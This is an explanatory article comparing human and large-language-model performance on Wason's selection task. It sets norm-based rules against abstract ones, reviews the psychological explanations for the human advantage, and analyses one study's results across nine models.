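# Do large language models reason better about norms than about pure logic?

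## Logic puzzles, norms and the four-card task

Normative reasoning is reasoning about norms, which are rules about what people must, may or must not do. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists found that people solve a well-known logic problem far more often when its rule is a norm, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, than when it links arbitrary letters and numbers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and researchers now give them the same kind of problem to see whether they show the same advantage. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) argue that this matters in practice because a model that has to keep to social, ethical and legal principles needs to handle obligation and permission reliably.

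Much of the evidence comes from the selection task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. The solver sees a rule of the form "if p then q" and four cards, each with one side hidden, and must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with the two rules below.

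| | Letters and numbers | Nurses and gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has a capital letter. | If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves. |
| The cards | Each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. | Each stands for one incident. One side shows whether there was blood, the other whether the nurse wore gloves. |
| Visible sides | 7, 8, D, d | blood, no blood, gloves, no gloves |
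| Question | Which cards must you turn over to check the rule, and no more than you need? | The same. |

The answer to the letter problem is 7 and d. The 7 is odd, so a small letter on its back would break the rule. Turning the 8 is unnecessary because the rule covers only odd numbers. People are tempted to turn the D, but it can't reveal a violation, because an odd number on its back would fit the rule and the rule doesn't apply to even numbers. An odd number on the back of the d would break the rule, so that card matters even though it looks irrelevant because the rule mentions only capital letters.

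The nurse problem has the same structure, and its answer is "blood" and "no gloves". The rule was broken if the other side of the "blood" card says the nurse wore no gloves, or if the other side of the "no gloves" card says there was blood. The other two cards don't need checking, because the rule applies only when there is blood, and a nurse who wore gloves complied whether or not there was any.

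Only p together with not-q breaks the rule "if p then q", so only the p card and the not-q card could reveal a violation. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *Rational Analysis of the Selection Task*, connect this to the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that experiments can falsify a general law but never confirm one. On that reading, the task shows whether people look for falsifying cases unprompted.

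Researchers usually count an answer as correct only if it names both of the right cards and no others. Each card can be chosen or left out, which makes 16 possible selections, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Some experiments require exactly two cards, which leaves six possible pairs and raises the guessing rate to about 17%. Raw scores from different experiments are therefore not always directly comparable.

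### Four inferences from a conditional

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Four simple arguments start from a conditional rule, and two of them are valid. The examples all use the rule "if it rains, the ground gets wet."

| Inference | Form | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | p, so q | It is raining, so the ground is wet. | Yes |
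| Modus tollens | not q, so not p | The ground is not wet, so it is not raining. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | q, so p | The ground is wet, so it is raining. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | not p, so not q | It is not raining, so the ground is not wet. | No |

A burst pipe is enough to defeat both invalid arguments: the ground is wet and there is no rain.

Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, describe the correct answer to the four-card task as combining modus ponens, which picks out the p card, and modus tollens, which picks out the not-q card. Nearly everyone manages modus ponens, even on hard problems, but people tend to fail at modus tollens unless the subject matter helps them.

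Choosing the tempting D card is an example of affirming the consequent. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) study this kind of problem in people and models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They explain that solvers usually go wrong by confusing the contrapositive of the rule, which follows from it and which they should check, with the converse, which does not follow. In the letter problem, the contrapositive is "if a card has a small letter, the other side has an even number". The converse is "if a card has a capital letter, the other side has an odd number".

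The same four forms apply to norms. Ozeki and colleagues give the example of a rule that all first-year students must submit assignments. If a student called Mia is not required to submit assignments, it follows by modus tollens that she is not a first-year student. But if Mia is not a first-year student, it does not follow that she is exempt, since other students may have to submit assignments too.

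Norms add a complication because people can break them without making them false. The premise about Mia concerns what Mia is *required* to do. We cannot infer Mia's year from the fact that Mia did not submit anything, because Mia may have broken the rule. A card with 7 on one side and d on the other makes the letter rule false, whereas a nurse with bare hands breaks the glove rule but leaves it in force.

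Validity is also a technical standard, and it sometimes differs from what people would accept in conversation. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) give an argument whose premise is that 2 + 2 is not 5 and whose conclusion is that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. The argument is valid in classical logic, which treats any conditional with a false "if" part as true, but most people would reject it. The two standards do not differ in this way on the selection task, but they do on some arguments about obligation and permission, where the experimenter's choice of standard affects which answers are marked correct.

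### How often people get it right

In Wason's early experiments, the rule was that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the cards showed A, K, 4 and 7. Only five of the first 128 students chose the correct pair, A and 7, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. The most common answer was A and 4, chosen by 46%, and another 33% chose A alone.

Later work also finds low success on abstract rules. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) put the usual rate below 10%, and Seals and Shalin put it at 10 to 20%. On standard social rules, most people succeed. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people see that the beer drinker and the 16-year-old need checking. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and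 Cosmides (2002) report 65 to 80% correct on "social contracts" like this one, which attach a requirement to a benefit, and 5 to 30% on almost any other conditional. Social contracts are a narrower class than norms in general. The glove rule, for instance, protects the nurse and offers no benefit in exchange.

The broadest count is *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017), which pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by type of rule. "Everyday" rules had ordinary content but no obligation, such as one linking destinations to means of transport.

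| Cards chosen | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Norms (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| p and q | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| p, q and not q | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| p and not q (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These percentages exclude participants who made any other selection, so they slightly overstate the share who solved the task. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues discuss, 20 of 351 participants chose the correct pair, which is 6% of all participants but 9% of those who made one of the four selections in the table.

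People scored 10 percentage points higher on rules with ordinary content than on abstract rules, and 45 points higher on norms. This suggests that norms help people for some reason beyond their ordinary content, though psychologists disagree about what it is. The comparison is also imperfect because the pooled experiments differed in many ways. With norms, participants typically looked for people who might be breaking the rule, whereas with abstract rules they tested whether the rule was true.

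### Three comparisons under one name

Here, "normative" means "about norms", as does "deontic", the term logicians prefer. Psychologists often use "normative" in another sense, for whatever logic or probability prescribes. *Psychology Classics* (2012), a teaching page on Wason's task, uses the phrase "logically correct (normative) answer". By that usage, 7 and d would be the normative answer even though the problem involves no norm.

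A *normative advantage* is higher accuracy on problems about norms than on problems of the same logical form that are not about norms. The non-normative problems vary from study to study, and the literature often treats three different comparisons as one.

Abe and colleagues compare norms with arbitrary rules. Their norms contain an expression such as "must", "need to" or "must not". Their other rules, which they call descriptive, join two things with no commonsense connection, such as a rule that every card with a multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on its back. The norms impose an obligation, and they may also make more sense as rules that somebody would have. Either difference could lead to higher scores on the norms.

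Researchers can also compare reasoning about norms with reasoning about what is certain or possible, which logicians call *epistemic*. The two have a parallel structure, with certainty corresponding to obligation and possibility to permission. Ozeki and colleagues use this parallel to build matched problems. In one, if a daily shower is not mandatory, going without one is acceptable. In the other, if it is not certain that the economy will recover quickly, it might not recover quickly. Both arguments are valid, have the same form and concern ordinary life, so better performance on the shower problem would be harder to attribute to strange content in the economy problem.

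Finally, researchers can compare familiar content with unfamiliar content, and they can do so without switching from norms to something else. "If a person is driving, they must have a driver's license" and "if a person is driving, they must have a book bag" both impose a requirement, but only the first requirement exists in the real world. The pair comes from Seals and Shalin, who varied familiarity separately from whether a rule was social. Ozeki and colleagues include norms that agree with common sense (it is not obligatory to eat breakfast), norms that contradict it (it is not obligatory to care for your children), and norms that contain made-up words (it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet). When accuracy changes with the subject matter while the logical form stays the same, psychologists call this a *content effect*.

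A result on one of these comparisons does not settle the others. A model could do better on the glove rule than on the odd-number rule only because its training data contained many sentences about blood and gloves. If so, it should do worse on an unfamiliar norm, such as one requiring visitors to enter a room whenever a lamp is on, and well on a familiar rule that does not require anyone to do anything.

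Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consistently outperformed human participants on a rule-based deductive task. A model can outperform people on such a task and still perform differently on norms than on other rules.

### Models, prompts and the three positions

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Through this training it learns which sentences are likely, and this reflects much of what people know and believe. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the instructions and the problem, while a *few-shot* prompt adds one or more worked examples.

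*Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, without changing the model itself. A *reasoning model* has had extra training to write out a long chain of steps before answering, so it does this without being asked. Some developers release models with and without this training from the same starting point, which lets researchers compare the two, as Ozeki and colleagues did in their 2026 paper.

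Researchers' findings support three positions on whether models reason better about norms. The first is that models share the human advantage, which is supported mainly by Abe and colleagues' finding that models were more accurate on norms than on arbitrary rules. The second is that models do well on norms because the content is believable, just as they did well in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments on other problems whose content fits what they have learned about the world. The third is that norms give no general advantage, since Ozeki and colleagues found in 2025 that, on matched problems, models did better on norms in one task and worse in another.

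## Why people do better with rules about conduct

Whether we should expect a language model to share the human advantage on norms depends on where that advantage comes from. Psychologists have proposed four main sources: memories of similar cases, general patterns learned from experience, an evolved ability to detect cheaters, and an interest in who gains or loses when someone breaks a rule. Other researchers argue that a norm turns the selection task into a different task.

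### Memory of familiar cases

In 1982, the psychologists Griggs and Cox gave participants the drinking-age problem, asking them to imagine being a police officer in a bar. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) gives a success rate of 75% for a rule of this kind.

Griggs and Cox used memory to explain why people do better with rules about conduct than with abstract rules. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, quotes their hypothesis that people do better when a problem lets them recall experience with its subject, with the relationship in the rule, and with a counterexample. Someone who has seen a 16-year-old drinking beer already knows what a violation looks like and can pick the right cards without working through the logic, but people have no such memories to draw on for a rule about odd numbers and capital letters.

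Memory could also explain why some everyday rules helped in one experiment but not in another. Students in London did well on a rule linking cities to means of transport, but students in Plymouth showed a smaller benefit or none. Griggs and Cox suggested that the Plymouth students lived farther from the cities in the rule and had probably made fewer of the journeys.

Familiarity alone does not seem to be enough to make people reason well about a rule. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) point out in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* that people do poorly even on rules about their own breakfasts, such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice". Cosmides counted 19 earlier experiments on everyday rules that were not social contracts. Three found a substantial improvement over abstract rules, two found a weak one, and 14 found none. All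 16 experiments with ordinary social contracts found a substantial improvement.

### Learned schemas

Cheng and Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general patterns, which they called pragmatic reasoning schemas, from recurring situations. One schema covers permission, where a person must meet a precondition before taking an action. It directs attention to anyone who has taken the action and anyone who has not met the precondition. People who recognise a rule as a permission can therefore solve the task even if the rule is new to them.

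Their first experiment used two rules that participants were unlikely to know. One required a 20-cent stamp on sealed letters, and the other required an immigration form to list cholera. Each participant saw one rule with an explanation of its purpose and one without. With the explanation, 85 to 90% chose the correct cards, significantly more than without it.

The second experiment removed the concrete content. Participants imagined they were an authority checking regulations that required anyone who takes "action A" to satisfy "precondition P" first. On this problem, 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% on a rule linking the letter A to the number 4.

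Memories of particular violations can't easily explain the result, since nobody has watched someone break a rule about "action A". Cosmides objects that the comparison was uneven because the permission problem came with a setting and restated its rule in other words, while the card problem had neither. She adds that everyone has long experience of preconditions in general. She suggests that it would be fairer to compare the permission rule with an equally general rule about cause and effect, such as "if one takes action A, then situation B will occur".

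### Detecting cheaters

Cosmides's own explanation is evolutionary. Two people can both gain from an exchange, but this kind of cooperation cannot evolve if some individuals take the benefit without giving anything in return and the others cannot detect them. Cosmides therefore argues that natural selection gave people a "look for cheaters" procedure, which draws attention to anyone who has taken a benefit and anyone who has not given anything in return. This is a claim of *domain specificity*, the view that reasoning about different subjects uses different mental mechanisms.

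To test this explanation separately from familiarity, Cosmides invented rules that no participant could have met, such as a rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava was a rationed benefit that men needed a tattoo to eat. In another, the same sentence described a pattern in what men ate. Tattooed and untattooed men lived in different places, and perhaps ate whatever was most available there.

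In the first experiment, 75% of 24 Harvard undergraduates chose the correct cards when the unfamiliar rule was a social contract, but few did when it was descriptive. In a second experiment with another 24 students, 25% chose correctly when the unfamiliar rule was descriptive. If familiarity were the whole explanation, both kinds of rule should have been equally hard.

Cosmides also swapped the two halves of the rule. In this "switched" version, the cards that could reveal a cheater are no longer the logically correct ones.

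| | Standard rule | Switched rule |
|---|---|---|
| General form | If you take the benefit, you pay the cost. | If you pay the cost, you take the benefit. |
| Example | If a man eats cassava root, he has a tattoo. | If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. |
| Cards that could reveal a cheater | Eats cassava, no tattoo | Eats cassava, no tattoo |
| Position of those cards in the rule | p and not q | q and not p |
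| Logically correct cards | Eats cassava, no tattoo | Tattoo, does not eat cassava |

People who follow logic should choose different cards when the rule changes. Cosmides and colleagues report that participants instead kept choosing the cards that would reveal a cheater, and so gave the logically wrong answer. On this account, a high score on ordinary norms does not mean that people reason more logically about them, because in those cases the cards that would reveal a cheater happen to be the logically correct ones.

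Sugiyama and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in a very different society by studying 21 Shiwiar, who live by hunting, fishing and gardening in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The participants did not read, so each card had two photographs behind small doors, and the experimenter asked about one card at a time.

Two of the three rules were social contracts. The standard one required anyone who eats a certain nut, said to be an aphrodisiac, to have a chest tattoo that marks married people. The switched one allowed a person who gives the speaker a basket of fish to use the speaker's motorboat. The third rule was descriptive and linked a green butterfly to a red flower.

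| Shiwiar participants who chose | Standard social contract | Switched social contract | Descriptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "benefit taken" card | 86% | 86% | n/a |
| The "requirement not met" card | 86% | 81% | n/a |
| Exactly p and not q | 33% | n/a | 14% |
| Exactly q and not p | n/a | 48% | 0% |

The Shiwiar chose the cheater cards about as often as Harvard students, 75 to 92% of whom had chosen them on similar problems. The Shiwiar more often asked to see additional cards, which lowered their scores when only the exact pair counted as correct. Sugiyama and colleagues attributed this to curiosity and the strangeness of being tested.

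The switched rule provides the stronger evidence. Ten of the 21 participants chose exactly the cheater's cards on it, and nobody chose that pair on the descriptive rule. On the standard rule, the difference was only seven people against three. Sugiyama and colleagues argue that an ability acquired through general learning would vary more between cultures. But people in every known society exchange goods and favours, so they could have learned to watch for cheaters from similar experiences.

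Brain damage provides some evidence on whether people reason about exchange with a separate mechanism. Furbach and Schon describe a patient, R.M., who completed 65 reasoning problems based on the selection task. R.M. scored 70% on precautions (rules about protecting oneself from a hazard), much like people without the injury, but 31 percentage points lower on social contracts. If a single ability handled all norms, the damage should have lowered both scores, though this is only one patient.

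### Roles and stakes

In 1991, Manktelow and Over proposed an explanation that needs no special mechanism for reasoning about exchange. They treated reasoning about norms as a form of decision-making, in which people attend to the *utility* of outcomes, meaning their value to someone. Which violation matters most to a person depends on that person's role.

Suppose a mother tells her son that if he tidies his room (p), he may go out to play (q). The mother breaks the agreement if he tidies his room and she keeps him in (p and not q). The son breaks it if he goes out without tidying (q and not p). Manktelow and Over found that participants chose different cards for a rule like this depending on whose perspective they took.

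Gigerenzer and Hug reported a similar effect in 1992. According to *Cooperation Detection and Deontic Reasoning in the Wason Selection Task*, by von Sydow, Hagmayer and colleagues, Gigerenzer and Hug's participants checked only the cases in which the other party could have cheated. An explanation based on utilities also covers the glove rule, where breaking the rule risks infection but cheats nobody.

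### Testing a rule or checking compliance

Another problem with comparing norms and arbitrary rules is that participants usually test whether an arbitrary rule is *true*, but accept a norm and check whether anyone has *broken* it. According to von Sydow and colleagues, Manktelow and Over were the first to point out, for the selection task, that violating a norm does not make it false.

Von Sydow and colleagues argue that the right cards for a norm depend on why someone is checking it. They asked 80 students to imagine sitting on a tribal council. Half the students had a rule that required bachelors to do something, and the other half had one that forbade bachelors to flee a losing battle. The council's job was either to punish people who broke the rule or to honour those who followed it.

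With the requirement, 10 of 20 students chose p and not q when the aim was to punish. When the aim was to honour, only one did, and 11 chose p and q. With the prohibition, the pattern reversed, because people break a prohibition by doing what it names. When the aim was to punish, 14 of 20 chose p and q, although *matching bias*, the tendency to pick the cards named in the rule, would produce the same answer. When the aim was to honour, seven chose p and not q and seven chose p and q.

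People therefore do not search for violators every time they see a norm. But the instructions made the council's purpose clear, so the experiment does not show what people do when nobody gives them a purpose.

Formal logic also treats the two kinds of rule differently. Furbach and Schon use standard deontic logic, the textbook formal logic of obligation and permission. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", they express a norm as

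p → O q

For the nurses, this reads "if blood is spilled, it is obligatory to wear gloves". Its contrapositive is

not O q → not p

or "if gloves are *not obligatory*, no blood was spilled". The "no gloves" card does not support this inference because, like Mia's missing assignments, it shows what someone did and not what was required. To make the card worth turning, Furbach and Schon add a second norm:

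not q → O not p

This means "if the nurse is not wearing gloves, it ought to be the case that no blood was spilled". The ordinary letter rule doesn't need this addition because its contrapositive already covers the not-q card.

In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) argue that the selection task cannot test for cheater detection. On their account, people rarely reason about the cards. Understanding the story makes some cards seem more relevant, and people choose those. A law usually makes violations seem relevant because its purpose is to forbid them, whereas a factual rule usually draws attention to cases that fit it.

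If that is right, changing the context should be able to make descriptive rules easy and norms hard. Sperber and Girotto report evidence of both. In one problem, the prince of an imaginary country with no unemployment benefits boasts that everyone of working age has a job. Although this rule is descriptive, 70% of participants chose the correct cards. People readily think of the counterexample, an unemployed person, and the boast sounds like a denial that any exist. In a version where the prince says instead that everyone over 65 is without a job, only 25% chose correctly.

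Participants checked whether a travel agency's clients had followed a rule requiring cholera immunisation for travel to East Africa. When the rule was in force, 62% chose p (clients travelling to East Africa) and not q (clients who had not been immunised). When the story said that the rule no longer applied but that some clients did not know this, 15% chose that pair, and 71% chose p and q (clients who had been immunised). The relevant clients were now those who might have had an unnecessary injection.

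Sperber and Girotto also dispute the evidence from switched rules, such as "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10." Only the speaker can break that promise, but the cards describe the people it was made to. To make sense of the question, participants have to read the offer as binding both sides, so that anyone who gets the $10 must hand over a watch. On that reading, q (got the $10) and not p (gave no watch) are the logical cards to choose, so choosing them no longer shows that people set logic aside to look for cheaters.

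Another objection is that some experiments asked about cheating directly. Sperber and Girotto wrote a story in which tourists trade cans of tomato sauce for bracelets, and gave each version to 30 people. When the question was only whether people had respected the rule, nobody chose p and not q, and 63% chose p and q. When the question also asked whether any tourists had been cheated, 57% chose p and not q.

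They then tried a law that requires people with a criminal conviction to always carry an identity card and offers them no benefit in exchange. With this law, 47% of participants chose correctly and none chose p and q. An exchange was therefore not enough to make participants look for cheaters, and they looked for violations without one.

### Norms that do not reveal cheaters

Cosmides and colleagues returned to the topic in 2010 with experiments in which every rule was a norm and every question was about violations. They varied whether breaking the rule would bring a benefit. Each version had 25 participants.

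| Norm | Correct |
|---|---|
| Anyone going out at night must tie a red volcanic rock to an ankle | 80% |
| Anyone staying home at night must do so | 52% |
| Anyone taking out the garbage must do so | 44% |
| The garbage rule, in a story where the rock protects against hazards | 72% |
| A store manager must approve sales over $30 | 72% |
| A store manager must sign blue inventory forms | 48% |
| Store clerks must file blue inventory forms in a metal bin | 32% |

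The first two rules differ by only two words, but students generally enjoy going out and are neutral about staying home. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that social contracts and precautions prompt people to look for violations, but norms as a class do not. They attribute the effect of precautions to a separate evolved mechanism.

The next experiment used the same social contract in every condition: only students who live in a certain town may attend its excellent high school. Participants checked the work of volunteers who assigned children to schools. When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 68% of participants chose the correct cards. This fell to 45% when the volunteers were angry and might have broken the rule to embarrass their supervisor, and to 27% when they were absent-minded and might have made innocent mistakes.

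A final experiment independently varied whether the volunteers intended to break the rule, whether they could benefit from doing so, and whether they had the opportunity. To limit opportunity, the story replaced the students' names with code numbers, so a mother could not tell which documents were her child's.

| Conditions present | Correct |
|---|---|
| Intent, benefit and opportunity | 64% |
| Any two of the three | 46% |
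| One or none | 26% |

These results are a problem for the permission schema, because every rule in the experiments was a permission with a precondition. They also count against a simple version of the utility account. A child who gets a place by mistake costs the town's taxpayers as much as one whose mother cheated, yet participants were much worse at looking for mistakes. The difference between testing truth and checking compliance cannot be the whole explanation either, since participants checked compliance in every version.

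The evidence for the broader conclusion about norms is weaker. In the first table, people scored between 32 and 52% on norms without a benefit, which is lower than on social contracts but higher than the 5 to 30% that Cosmides and colleagues give for descriptive rules. People did worse on two other norms that were not social contracts than on the "innocent mistakes" version. Scores on norms therefore vary widely, and a benefit or a suspected cheat raises them, but many ordinary norms may still be somewhat easier than arbitrary rules.

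Relevance might also explain the results of the school experiments, because a story about mothers scheming for their children makes violations more interesting than one about forgetful volunteers does. Cosmides and colleagues reply that violations should be most relevant when people cheat despite the code numbers, because that would show that the safeguard had failed, yet only 46% of participants answered correctly in that condition. A defender of the relevance account could answer that the safeguard also makes violations seem less likely, and so less worth looking for.

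Later work has not settled how many mechanisms there are. *Deontic Reasoning and Wason's Selection Task*, by Martín and Valiña, reviews research from 2010 to 2025, including a 2018 study by Sivan, Curry and Van Lissa. Sivan and colleagues found that people detect violations of moral rules better than violations of neutral ones, and they favoured an explanation based on one common mechanism over one based on several. By contrast, Yang, Liang and Wang used rules about village leaders in China and concluded in 2025 that people everywhere have a mechanism for detecting cheaters.

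### Is it the word "must"?

Norms usually differ from other rules in both wording and setting. They contain a word such as "must", and they come with a story about police officers, nurses or tribal elders. *Exploring the Role of Deontic Reasoning and World Knowledge* (Martín and Valiña, 2025) reports an experiment with human participants that varied wording and setting independently. Some participants saw a rule with "must" and others saw a plain statement, with or without a scenario.

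The rules also varied in content. One linked the word "bricklayer" on a card to "hard hat", which matches a real safety requirement. Another linked "cat" to "rose", which are familiar words with no sensible connection. Participants did best on problems like the bricklayer one and worst on problems like the cat one. Those who had a scenario did better when the task was framed as a norm.

Martín and Valiña conclude that an explicit "must" alone does not make people reason better about a rule. Adding the word to an arbitrary rule does not give people a reason for the rule or help them picture someone breaking it.

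### What the explanations predict for a language model

The psychologists' theories are about people, so applying them to language models takes some extrapolation. A model has no evolutionary history, has never traded with anyone, and loses nothing when someone breaks a rule.

| Explanation of the human advantage | What it predicts for a model |
|---|---|
| Memory of familiar cases | Better performance on norms whose violations often appear in text, such as underage drinking. No advantage on invented norms, and an equal advantage on familiar rules that are not norms. |
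| Learned schemas | An advantage on all permissions and obligations, including invented ones, if text alone is enough to learn the schema. |
| Evolved cheater detection | No advantage from an evolved mechanism, because the model has none. Any advantage would have to come from imitating people who do. |
| Roles and utilities | No stakes of its own, but different choices when the prompt assigns it a different role. |
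| Truth versus compliance | An advantage when one problem asks about truth and the other about violations, which should shrink when both ask the same thing. |
| Relevance | High scores on any rule, norm or not, when the context makes a violation stand out. |

The evolutionary prediction is the hardest to test. People who look for cheaters also write about cheating, so a model could learn from their writing to choose q and not-p on a switched social contract. This would show that the pattern can be learned from text alone, but not that people learn it that way. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model could miss the pattern by following the literal logic of the rule.

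Invented norms offer a clearer test of the memory and schema accounts. If a model's training data contains nothing like the norm, the schema account predicts an advantage and the memory account predicts none. The cassava rule is an invented norm, but Cosmides published it in 1989 and many later papers discuss it, so the puzzle and its answer may well be in the training data. A fair test needs new norms matched with equally new rules that are not norms, and the same task for both.

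## The case that models share the human advantage

The most direct evidence that language models share the human advantage is an experiment on nine models that Abe and colleagues published in March 2026. Half of their selection-task problems used norms and half used arbitrary descriptive rules, and every model did better on the norms. The researchers also examined the wrong answers to see whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

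### New problems for nine models

Abe and colleagues drafted 20 norms and 20 descriptive rules with another language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then checked and substantially revised them by hand. They then made three more versions of each norm and rule by adding "not" to its first half, its second half or both, for a total of 160 problems.

Some of the norms are unlikely to exist anywhere. One requires a guard to unlock a door if it is sunny, and another requires a lawyer to file a document with the court if a car is not in front of the building. A model's training data probably contains no examples of people breaking these rules, so success on them would fit the schema account better than the memory account. But the norms describe people doing familiar things, unlike the rule about multiples of 3 and musical instruments.

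The sample prompt tells the model to flip only the cards needed "to verify if the following rule holds true", and does not mention violations. Read literally, this task is impossible for a norm, because breaking a norm does not make it false. Abe and colleagues count the cards that could reveal a violation as correct, so a model has to treat the question as one about compliance. In experiments on people, the instructions for norms usually make clear that the task is to check compliance.

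Four of the nine are reasoning models: two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. The other five are Meta's Llama 3.3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Anyone can download all nine. The number after each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

Abe and colleagues tested each model with a zero-shot prompt and with a few-shot prompt that included one worked example of a norm and one of a descriptive rule. They also gave the five models without reasoning training a chain-of-thought prompt. On the other two prompts, they initially limited these five models to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to list card numbers but not to reason in writing.

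### Accuracy

The table gives the zero-shot scores, which count only the exact pair of cards as correct.

| Model | Norms | Descriptive rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B (reasoning) | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 |
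| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5.0 |

In Abe and colleagues' tests, models scored higher on norms than on pure logic in all 23 combinations of model and prompt, by 5 to 45 points. Their text gives the maximum as 41.2, but their table shows 45 for Qwen3 14B. That largest gap equals the human gap in Ragni and colleagues' pooled experiments.

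The size of the gap is a poor guide to how strongly a model favours norms. In the Gemma family the gap grew with model size, from 5 points to 30 to 39, but the smallest model did badly on everything, which left little room for a gap. The larger Qwen3 had a smaller gap than the 14B version because both were almost perfect on norms, so the larger model could improve only on descriptive rules.

Prompting changed the scores a lot, and not always for the better. The two worked examples raised gpt-oss 20B's score from 68% to 91% on norms and from 40% to 50% on descriptive rules. OLMo's scores barely changed, but it made different errors. On norms with no "not" in the first half, it usually chose the p card before seeing the examples and never did afterward.

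Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama's score on norms from 63% to 84% but lowered its score on descriptive rules from 53% to 45%, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 39. It lowered Gemma 12B's scores on both.

The consistency across models is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than 23 independent experiments would be, because all the models answered the same problems and the 80 norms are variations on only 20. A few unusually easy norms, or a few confusing descriptive rules, could shift every comparison in the same direction. The smallest gap, 5 points, is also only four problems, since there were 80 of each kind.

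### Missing cards and extra cards

Strict scoring accounts for much of the gap among the strongest models. Abe and colleagues report how often each model chose each card, so one can calculate how often three of the models chose both correct cards, with or without others.

| Model (zero-shot) | Exactly the right cards: norms | Exactly the right cards: descriptive | Both right cards, extras allowed: norms | Both right cards, extras allowed: descriptive |
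|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 60% | 99% | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98% | 53% | 98% | about 82% |

If extra cards did not count as errors, the gap for gpt-oss 120B would shrink from 30 points to 5. This model nearly always chose the card that could break a descriptive rule, but often turned another one as well. Turning extra cards may be defensible, since the sample prompt does not state what kind of item is on each hidden side.

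Gemma 27B, by contrast, included both correct cards on at least 78% of norms but on no more than 43% of descriptive rules, so most of its gap between the two comes from leaving out a correct card.

The problems with no "not" in the rule are the closest to the usual human experiments. On these, Gemma 27B selected the crucial not-q card for 75% of norms and for none of the descriptive rules. Five other models also selected it more often for norms. But the smallest Gemma never selected it for either, and gpt-oss 20B and OLMo selected it slightly less often for norms (55% against 70%, and 10% against 15%). Although every model was more accurate overall on norms, some were no better at finding the card that people typically miss.

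### Two explanations of the usual mistake

People who fail the letter problem often turn the 7 and the D. Wason attributed this to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit a rule rather than cases that could break it. Later psychologists proposed matching bias instead, a tendency to pick the cards named in the rule even when the rule puts a "not" in front of them. The rule mentions odd numbers and capital letters, so both explanations predict the same two cards.

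In 1973, the psychologists Evans and Lynch separated the two explanations by adding "not" to rules. To illustrate this with one of Abe and colleagues' norms, suppose the cards show "lamp on", "lamp off", "visitor enters" and "visitor stays out".

| Rule | Correct cards | Confirmation bias predicts | Matching bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room. | on, stays out | on, enters | on, enters |
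| If the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter the room. | on, enters | on, stays out | on, enters |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must enter the room. | off, stays out | off, enters | on, enters |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must not enter the room. | off, enters | off, stays out | on, enters |

A solver with matching bias always chooses the two cards that match the items named in the rule, even when the rule negates one of them. For "if the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter", those cards are "lamp on" and "visitor enters", which happen to be correct. Matching bias can therefore raise a score without any logical reasoning.

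People show this pattern clearly. Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, gave 1,326 people online one problem each. With rules of the form "if a card has an A, it has a 3 on the back", 4% chose exactly the right cards. With rules of the form "if a card has an A, it does not have a 3 on the back", 41% did. About half of the participants turned the 3 in each case, but turning it was correct only in the second.

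The success rates for the other two patterns were 12% and 8%, so the average over all four was about 16%. Abe and colleagues' scores also average over four patterns, so the 16% average is a fairer human comparison for their descriptive rules than results from affirmative rules alone. Eight of the nine models scored higher than 16%.

### Which cards the models chose

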